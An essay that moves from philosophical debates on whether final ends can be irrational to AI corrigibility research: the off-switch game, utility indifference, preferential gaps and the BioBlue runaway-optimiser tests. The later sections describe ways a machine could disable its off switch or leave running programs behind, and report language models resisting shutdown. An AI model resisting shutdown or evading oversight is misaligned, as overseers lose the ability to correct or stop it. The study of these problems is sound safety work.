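| She abstains while craving | 3 |
| She plays in moderation, without the craving | 8 |

While she has the craving, she indulges it, because she values indulging it at 5 and an evening spent fighting it at 3. She values a quiet evening without the craving at 8, so she would accept a treatment that removed it if the treatment's drawbacks lowered that value by less than 3. Her preferences are consistent, since a quiet evening without the craving is a different outcome from an evening spent fighting it. An observer who recorded only how much she played might conclude that she was happy with her habit.

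A rational agent can prefer to lose one of her preferences, even though the collector refuses the gardening pill. If the chess player cared only about how many games she played, she too would prefer to keep the preferences she has. But she also cares about the craving, so she can judge that she would be better off without it.

Her utility function ranks life without the craving above life with it, both before and after the treatment. She has removed something she disliked about herself, as she might have a bad tooth pulled, without changing her standard for judging outcomes.

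If indulging the craving were worth 9 to her, she would refuse the treatment even if it were free. She would then resemble Frankfurt's willing addict. As Scanlon explains, Frankfurt thinks that this addict acts freely when he takes the drug but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on. This is a fault in how his desires control him. He would have it even if he were addicted to visiting the sick, and it gives him no reason to want anything else.

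### Is there a highest preference?

One objection is that if an agent wants to change her utility function, it can't have been her real one. The chess player's willingness to pay for the treatment shows that her real utility function already ranked life without the craving higher. We could say that she has a second function for judging the first, but then we would need a third to determine whether she would ever want to change the second. The series either never ends or ends with a function she would never want to change.

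This objection goes too far, because the collector who becomes a gardener in exchange for her neighbour's 70 stamps does give up her real utility function. But the objection shows that her reason for giving it up can't be that she finds it mistaken, since she has no other standard to judge it by.

Frankfurt tries to end the series with a commitment. When someone identifies decisively with one of her desires, he says, she has decided that no further questions about it remain. In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have any special authority. The desire about desires may even be the one a person would be better off without. For example, a girl brought up to think ambition unladylike may wish she cared less about winning at chess, and we might hope that her desire to win prevails.

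A better reply to the regress is that people hold several evaluations at once, and none has a settled place at the top. The chess player may love the game, think it takes up too much of her life, admire people who give themselves entirely to one pursuit, and suspect that this admiration is vanity. Any of these attitudes can lead her to question another. When she wonders whether to play less, she has no final ranking to consult, so she has to work out how much each attitude should count.

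Her preferences may then be incomplete, like those of the woman choosing between law and poetry. She can settle them even if she has no higher preference that requires a particular answer. Sen didn't assume that a person's ranking of rankings would be complete either.

This reply describes most people better than the regress does, but it implies that the chess player isn't an expected-utility maximiser until she has made up her mind. It also works only if her attitudes conflict, so it doesn't apply to a collector who loves stamps, approves of loving them and admires other devoted collectors, because those evaluations all agree.

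### Would the desire survive the facts?

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that someone could fail even if she approved of everything she wanted. She must repeatedly and vividly bring to mind all the available information that bears on a desire, at times when the information could affect her. Nobody may praise or scold her while she does this, because only the facts are supposed to influence the desire. The desire is irrational if this process would eliminate it, and rational otherwise. Brandt called the process "cognitive psychotherapy", as Piper notes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*.

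Brandt's test goes further than Hume, because a desire can fail it without depending on any false belief. Suppose a man who often went hungry as a child now fills his house with tinned food. He knows he can afford to eat, but that knowledge has never weakened his urge to buy more tins. Brandt would call the urge irrational if the man would lose it by dwelling on his bank balance and the supermarket across the road.

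Brandt's test depends on psychological facts about how people acquire and lose desires, which leads to some odd results. A desire may pass just because it is so deeply ingrained that no amount of information could change it. A harmless desire may also fail. Allan Gibbard gives the example of someone who would be too disgusted to enjoy eating in company if he vividly imagined what was going on inside the other diners. It doesn't follow that he is irrational to enjoy dinner with friends.

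The collector could try the test by spending her evenings thinking about the friends she no longer sees, what she has spent, and how many years she has left. Brandt would judge her desire irrational if this would make her lose interest in stamps, even though she endorses it now, but he would have to call it rational if she would still be as keen as before.

A Humean can accept that vivid exposure to the facts would change what the stamp collector wants, but deny that this proves she was irrational, since a fever might change her desires too. Brandt could reply that people generally want their desires to fit the facts, so most of us would have a reason to care whether ours would survive this test. That seems true, but it appeals to another desire. If the collector doesn't mind whether her love of stamps would survive, it is hard to see what mistake she makes by ignoring the test.

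### Pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought some preferences were irrational because of their content. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a Tuesday. He would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and that he will be the one in pain. He has no superstitions about the day, and when Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone.

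Parfit considers this irrational because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. Many people care less about pains in the distant future, and they may be wrong to, but distance in time, unlike the name of the day, is at least the sort of thing people can take to matter.

On any given day, the man's preferences can satisfy all the axioms. Suppose his utility falls by 1 for each hour of pain he cares about, and on Monday he must choose between ten hours of pain on Tuesday and one hour on Wednesday. On Monday he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, so the utilities are 0 and −1 and he chooses Tuesday. Once Tuesday arrives, he does care about it, so the utilities are −10 and −1 and he prefers Wednesday. A clinic could charge him on Monday to move his appointment from Wednesday to Tuesday, then charge him again on Tuesday to move it back.

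Humeans can therefore explain what is wrong with him without criticising the content of his preferences, because his Monday preferences conflict with his Tuesday ones and he can foresee the conflict. To test whether the content is irrational in itself, we would have to remove the conflict by supposing that he doesn't mind the pain even on Tuesday. But if he doesn't mind it while he is feeling it, we may doubt that it is agony.

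Sharon Street defended a Humean view of the case in 2009, arguing that if we fill in the details so that the man is fully coherent, he seems very strange but is no longer obviously making a mistake. This weakens Parfit's example considerably. The original man seems irrational largely because we know he will be screaming on Tuesday and wishing he had chosen Wednesday.

Even if Parfit is right, an endorsed obsession needn't be arbitrary in the same way. A collector who valued only the stamps she bought on Tuesdays would match his example well, but an ordinary collector can say what she likes about stamps, such as the engraving, the history, and the search for a missing one. Her family may answer that friendship has merits too, and that she is ignoring them. Parfit would agree, because he thought that some things give us reasons to care about them whether or not we do. Humeans deny this, and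 Parfit's Tuesday example won't persuade them that friendship gives us such reasons.

### Deliberating about final ends

Other philosophers start from the fact that people seem to reason about their final ends all the time. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson argues that they often do this by making a vague end more specific. The chess player wants to be serious about chess and to be a good friend. If she takes being serious about chess to mean never missing a tournament, the two ends conflict. She might decide on reflection that it means studying hard and playing her best when she plays, which leaves her free to miss a tournament for a friend's wedding.

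Playing her best is now part of what being serious about chess means to her, rather than a means to it. She also hasn't measured both ends against some third thing she wants more. Richardson thinks she can judge the result by how well all her ends fit together and help make sense of one another. In doing so, she can revise any of them, including the one that matters most to her.

In "Choosing Ends" (1994), David Schmidtz argues that a person can have a good reason to acquire a final end, which is something she pursues for its own sake. The reason can come from what he calls a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, which people achieve by coming to have other ends. Someone who wants to settle on a career, for example, achieves this by choosing one, and may then come to care about medicine or teaching for its own sake. Wanting something to live for is a broader example. A person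 who acquires a final end in this way doesn't then pursue it for the reason she acquired it.

Both accounts could help a collector who endorses her obsession, if she can say more about it than that she wants stamps. She may say she is preserving a piece of history. On Richardson's account, she could then ask whether keeping 10,000 stamps in a locked cupboard is a good way to understand that end. She might decide to lend them to a museum and remain just as devoted to them. On Schmidtz's account, if she took up stamps after a bereavement because she needed something to live for, she could ask whether they still give her that. If they do, she would have no complaint, even if her family disliked the hobby.

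Hume could accept nearly all of this. The chess player reinterprets one end because she cares about another, and the bereaved woman looks for a hobby because she wants something to live for. Each is reasoning about how to serve a desire she already has. Richardson can fairly object that calling any desire the master is misleading if the agent is willing to revise every one in light of the rest. His account seems closer than Hume's to how people think about their lives.

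Reasoning that makes ends precise and fits them together can't do much with someone who has only one end and has already made it precise. The collector who wants as many stamps as possible has no other ends to fit together with that one, and she doesn't want the stamps for any further purpose.

### Can an agent choose to be a maximiser?

An agent who can question her ends might also question whether to maximise utility at all. Piper's chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* argues that no utility-maximiser could rationally choose maximisation as an absolute final end, one that overrides all others.

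Suppose an agent considers making utility maximisation her highest end. To choose this end as a maximiser would, she has to compare it with the alternatives and find that she would give up less by adopting it than by adopting any of them. The comparison makes sense only if she could do without maximising. But if every rational choice maximises utility, she can't do without it, because she is already maximising in making the comparison.

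Someone who spends every Saturday evening looking for the best possible film might decide to watch the first decent one she finds, because she judges that the search isn't worth the time it takes. She stops maximising when choosing films in order to maximise her utility overall. But she can't use the same kind of calculation to decide whether to maximise her utility overall, because in using it she would already be assuming that she should.

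Piper concludes that maximising can be an end only as one value among others, such as honesty or good taste, which an agent may rank or reject by some other standard. She thinks an observer can still use maximisation to identify rational actions, and that most of her criticisms also apply to expected utility.

The usual reply to Piper's argument is that maximising isn't an end in expected-utility theory, since utility only represents what an agent already wants. Piper anticipates that economists may say this. The reply protects the theory, but it also means that a maximiser can't justify being one by showing that it has the highest expected utility, because that would assume the conclusion. Even if the collector's family can't say why she should want something other than stamps, she can't use her own method of choosing to show why anyone should be a maximiser. Piper thinks a standard of rational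 consistency has to come first.

### An obsession with nothing else wrong with it

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. He earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls doubted that such a person could exist, but accepted that if one did, counting grass would be good for him.

In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Piper says that spending one's evenings howling at the moon seems patently irrational, and that the utility-maximising model can't explain why. Elsewhere in her book, she describes someone who lies unwashed in a hotel room, living on codeine and old films while well-paid employees look after him and his financial empire. She says a Humean can at most call such a life pathological in a psychiatric sense. She thinks pathology and irrationality must be connected somehow, and that the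 Humean view leaves this connection out.

A Humean can explain much of the apparent irrationality by pointing out that we rarely meet anyone like this who wants nothing else. A real man in that hotel room is probably frightened of something that won't hurt him, or addicted to a drug he would like to give up, or neglecting people he misses. These are false beliefs or conflicting desires, which a Humean can criticise. When we try to imagine him without them, we may still be reacting to people we have known who had them.

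A man who spends his life counting blades of grass might know all the facts, have consistent preferences, and choose the same life again. Humeans can agree that his life is narrow, or that he owes more to other people, but they deny that he has made an error in reasoning. If he accepts that his life is narrow and asks why that should matter to him, they don't think we can prove that it should. They think we can only look for something else he cares about, or try to get him to care about something new.

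Piper argues that if the utility-maximising model gives no grounds for condemning such ends, either the model is flawed or rationality matters less to how we think of ourselves than many philosophers have supposed. Hume would have accepted that it matters less. He thought only another desire could oppose a desire, so the collector's family might do better to appeal to something else she wants, for instance by inviting her to dinner, than to argue with her about stamps.

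## Can an agent be unsure of its own objective and so correct it?

The collector's family can't argue her out of her aim, because she knows exactly what it is and has no other standard for judging it. An agent that is unsure of its objective might be easier to correct, since it could discover that it has been pursuing the wrong thing. Some researchers want to build machines like this, so that people can redirect them without resistance.

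### Learning an objective

Suppose the collector goes into hospital and asks her nephew to look after her affairs. He wants to do whatever she would want, and so far he has been buying stamps. If she tells him that she would rather keep the money, he will stop, because he has learned something about her wishes, just as the person with the umbrella learns from a new forecast. His final goal is still to serve her wishes, though an observer might think he had lost interest in stamps.

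In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a rule for artificial agents of this kind. The agent has a list of candidate utility functions, u₁ to uₙ, and a probability that each is the right one. It values an act a at

V(a) = P(u₁)·EU₁(a) + P(u₂)·EU₂(a) + … + P(uₙ)·EUₙ(a),

where EU₁(a) is the act's expected utility if u₁ is the right function, and so on. New evidence changes the probabilities and leaves the rule as it was.

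Say the nephew thinks there is a 60% chance that his aunt wants him to continue, in which case buying more stamps is worth 10. Otherwise she needs the money, and buying more is worth −20. Stopping is worth 0 in either case. His options are then worth:

- 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 if he continues
- 0 if he stops
- 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if he asks her and does as she says

Without asking, the best he can do is stop, so he should ask unless it would cost him more than 6. If he were certain that she wanted stamps, continuing and asking would each be worth 10. He would gain nothing from her answer, so even the price of a phone call would be reason not to ask.

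The nephew's uncertainty makes this difference only because he can find out more. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game*, an agent that can't learn more about its objective behaves as if it were certain of the average of the candidate objectives. If his aunt were unconscious, the nephew would act as if he were sure that buying stamps was worth −2.

Something also has to determine which candidate objective is right. For the nephew, that is what his aunt wants. He wouldn't take a pill that made him serve a neighbour's wishes instead, for the same reason that the collector refuses to become a gardener. Strictly speaking, he has one fixed objective and is unsure what it requires.

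People who are unsure of their own aims are often worse off than he is, because nobody can tell them the answer. The chess player might want whatever she would want on reflection, but be unsure whether that includes so much chess. She can ask her friends or take a month off, but neither will settle her question the way the aunt could settle his. If she has a preferential gap that no amount of thought would close, there may be no right answer for her to find.

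### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. In their game, the robot has a plan that would give a human some utility U, but it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It wants to maximise her utility, and it has three moves:

- It can carry out the plan at once, for instance by disabling its off switch first.
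- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her the plan and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

She needn't be able to describe her utility function. She only has to recognise whether this plan would be good for her.

Their first theorem assumes that she always allows good plans and stops bad ones. Waiting is then never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. Its advantage over the next best move is

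Δ = min{E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0)}.

The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off when the plan is good, and the second is what it would lose by acting at once when the plan is bad. With the nephew's numbers, the terms are 6 and 8, so waiting is better by 6, the smaller of the two.

The robot lets the human switch it off because her choice gives it information about its objective. If she pressed the switch at random, the value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting at once and switching off. That average can't exceed the better of the two, so the robot would have no reason to wait for her.

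### When deference runs out

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the plan is good. In the table, the payoffs are still 10 and −20, and the last column is for a human who is equally likely to choose wrongly whatever the plan is worth.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a reliable human | Advantage of waiting | Human error rate above which the robot won't wait |
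|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its plan will bypass anyone who might make a mistake, and sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off on the way. But a robot that is certain and wrong will reason the same way.

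They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ²·r − |μ|·c.

Here c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess, and r is the average rate at which her probability of allowing a plan increases with its utility. So the robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when her choices match her interests more closely.

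Learning about her reduces σ², so the more the robot learns, the less reason it has to defer to her. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. It does no harm if the robot has learned correctly what she wants, but people need an off switch mainly for the cases where it hasn't. Her response is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

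Designers can't avoid the problem by keeping the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was less certain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for the human, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

People's own preferential gaps can also weaken a machine's deference. Suppose the aunt can't compare two albums, but her nephew insists she pick one. She may pick the first today and the second next week. If he assumes she always prefers one or the other, he will conclude that she makes mistakes and trust her less. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this, and point out that developers commonly train language models on forced choices like this. They think a machine should allow that a person may have no preference.

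### When the right candidate is missing

The nephew might consider only two possibilities, that his aunt wants as many stamps as she can get or that she wants only rare ones. If she tells him to stop buying, he may infer that she is saving for something rare. He will never infer that she would rather have visitors, because he gives that a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a machine that chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. In one machine in ten, a programming error, a single wrong sign, changes the possible values to 2 and 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain which value is correct, but the risky act looks better either way, so it takes that act whatever the human tells it. Across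 all machines, this leads to the harmful outcome in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 the human could gain at best.

Giving her an off switch doesn't help if the machine can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty machine's calculations give it no reason to. The off-switch game theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the machine's beliefs about the human's utility are sound.

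One proposed safeguard is to have the machine obey every order for a trial period and act on its own afterwards only if it has predicted the orders well. Carey imagines a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it treats them as the same action. It passes the test by correctly predicting every time that the human will choose "that action", and once it acts on its own, it does the bad one for ever.

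He would rather have a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the rest of the machine is full of mistakes. The casino's ban on gamblers who asked to be banned has the same advantage, since it works whatever they later persuade themselves of.

### Putting rival objectives on a common scale

Dewey's rule adds together numbers from different utility functions, although utilities have no absolute size. In the nephew's case, the −20 comes from the candidate utility function in which his aunt needs the money. If we divide every number in that function by four, it still describes the same preferences, but continuing to buy is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. A nephew who couldn't reach his aunt would therefore stop buying on the original scale but continue on the new one.

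The case for asking depends less on the scale. If asking carries no penalty and she answers correctly, it is the best option on any scale, because the choice then depends only on whether continuing is better or worse than stopping under each candidate. But the advantage of asking is 6 on the first scale and 2 on the second, so with a penalty of 3 he would ask on the first scale and go on buying without asking on the second.

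Observing more of her choices doesn't solve this problem. Benavoli and colleagues note that a machine can learn from someone's preferences only how her utility function ranks the options. Her choices among gambles would also reveal the relative distances between outcomes, but not how a unit on one candidate's scale compares with a unit on another's.

We could rescale each function so that its best available outcome gets 1 and its worst gets 0. Continuing then scores 0.6 and stopping 0.4, so the nephew continues. Each candidate's influence is proportional to its probability, even if the choice is trivial according to one and disastrous according to another. Rescaling also fails for a function with no highest value. But without such a rule, a candidate with a 1% probability and values a million times larger than the rest could determine everything he does, much as a remote possibility can dominate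 the choices of a fanatical agent.

The nephew has a better option, because all his candidates describe the same woman. He can use Pettigrew's common unit and assume that a month of toothache would be equally bad for her whether or not she wants more stamps. This assumption is easier to accept when comparing two guesses about one person than when comparing a person with the chess player she might become.

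### Paying an agent not to mind

An agent might also be certain of its objective and still let people stop it. In the off-switch game, the human's preferences determine what counts as excessive, but the robot decides whether her judgement is worth waiting for. Other designs try to leave the decision entirely to the human.

The most direct fix is to wire in the off switch so that the machine can't disobey. In Carey's game, the human can then order the safe act and shut the machine down if it does anything else. She gets 1 from each of the nine machines in ten that work and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works, it will, and the human again loses 50. Rewarding the machine generously for shutting down is no better, because then the working machines shut down too.

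Utility indifference is a subtler method. Nate Soares and three colleagues examined it in 2015, building on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong. Suppose a machine expects to collect 80 stamps if it carries on. Its designers alter its utility function so that being shut down by a button press is worth as much to it as 80 stamps. It then has no reason to resist shutdown or to press the button itself.

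Carey shows how easily a simple version of this fails. If the machine could sell the button for parts before anyone pressed it and gain one stamp, it would compare 81 with 80 and sell the button. If removing the button lost it a stamp, it would leave the button alone. So whether people can stop the machine depends on a difference of one stamp. The designers could adjust the compensation to remove this difference, but then the machine would be indifferent and the theory wouldn't predict what it would do. The machine can't settle ties by deferring to the human either, because shutting down would always tie with its best option and it would always have to defer.

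With utility indifference, the person at the shutdown button judges whether the machine has gone too far, and the machine expects the same utility whatever she decides. It also has no reason to make sure that any programs it creates will obey her. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) warn in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that these programs might keep running after people shut down the original machine.

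### Gaps between long and short lives

Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorem rests on six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by reasoning backward, and that it cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. Under all six, the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

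An agent can avoid both results by having no preference between the two. Indifference would be too fragile, since adding one stamp to either option would make the agent prefer it. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferential gaps, where the lack of preference survives such small improvements. The agent would have preferences between histories in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between histories of different lengths.

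In 2025 he argued that, under some further conditions, such an agent would ignore how its choices affect its chance of running longer. Suppose a machine collects 8 stamps a day and will run for one or two days. It would lose one stamp by disabling the button.

| Choice | Stamps if it runs for one day | Stamps if it runs for two days |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 8 | 16 |
| Disable the button | 7 | 15 |

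If there is a 90% chance that someone will press the button after the first day, an ordinary maximiser expects 8.8 stamps from leaving it alone and 15 from disabling it, so it disables the button. Thornley's agent compares the choices one column at a time. It leaves the button alone because that is better in both columns.

The design relies on the agent losing something by resisting shutdown. If the machine could gain a stamp from the button's parts however long it ran, it would take the button apart, as in Carey's example. The gaps in its preferences also have to last, so the design might fail if Wentworth and Lorell are right that agents have an incentive to close them.

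Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make the machine worse at its work. Going by the table, this could happen if running out of power counts as shutting down, because a machine that ignores its chances of lasting longer won't give up a stamp to charge its battery.

Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows as much as people think, because an agent's preferences may depend on what others ask of it. His dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when asked. On this view, a machine could prefer to carry on, but prefer to stop when told to.

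### Giving the instruction priority

Benavoli and colleagues build a preference of this sort into their design. The machine serves a human whose preference about shutdown depends on her instruction, so if she says "shut down", she prefers that it shut down. They give this preference lexical priority over the task.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities is enough to keep a machine correctable in a one-round version of the off-switch game where the players might not see the whole situation.

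Lexical priority could itself create an obsession. A machine that put obeying every future instruction before everything else, as the collector does with stamps, might spend all its time guarding against the smallest chance of missing one. To avoid this, the priority would have to apply only to what the machine does after it receives an instruction.

Developers can state such a priority in words, but a model may not follow it. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutting down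 took priority over every other instruction, it still resisted 2% of the time. In a later test, researchers at DeepMind explained to three leading models how to comply, and the models stopped resisting. Thorstad adds that this was a single task in which carrying on would have harmed nobody.

With lexical priority, indifference or gaps, the machine will stop when told to, even if it is right that the human is making a mistake. None of these designs helps if the human is the one with the obsession. If the collector comes home from hospital and orders her machine to spend her savings on stamps, she won't use the off switch, even though it works.

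### Objectives with a target

Designers can also decide in advance how much is enough and give the machine a goal that it can fully satisfy. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would respect such limits. Each model did four tasks ten times, with 100 steps in each run.

In the simplest task, the model had to keep a measure of its simulated body near a target by choosing how much to eat, while random changes pushed it up or down. A second task had two such measures, each with its own target. In a third, the model had to split at most 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, and in a fourth, it had to harvest potatoes without using up the supply. After every step, the model saw the current levels and its rewards, which included penalties for straying too far from a target.

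Both models largely succeeded with one target. With two, they often began well and then kept consuming one resource long after passing its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini was 287 units over its target by step 28. It soon began raising its intake by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions. At step 99 it took 325 units and was 10,984 over. The rules didn't allow negative amounts, so it couldn't undo the excess, but it could have stopped adding to it.

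The models also had trouble dividing resources between two goals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 on and finished with 1,076 units for that goal and 154 for the other. Both models did much better when told that balance was beneficial. Even then, GPT-4o mini finished one run with 125 units for one goal and 1,105 for the other.

The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the failures and don't report how often each kind occurred. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say in a post about the same tests, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that some runs succeeded to the end. They prefer to examine runs one by one because the failures begin at different steps, which an average would hide. The results apply only to these two small models, and newer ones might do better or worse.

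Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations but don't test them. The models may fall back on maximising a single quantity when they are confused, or they may copy the pattern of their own recent answers. If they are copying, their overeating is more like the walker's habit of pacing the corridor on an injured knee than the collector's love of stamps. A model that repeated its last answer would overeat whatever its objective was, so correcting the objective wouldn't stop it.
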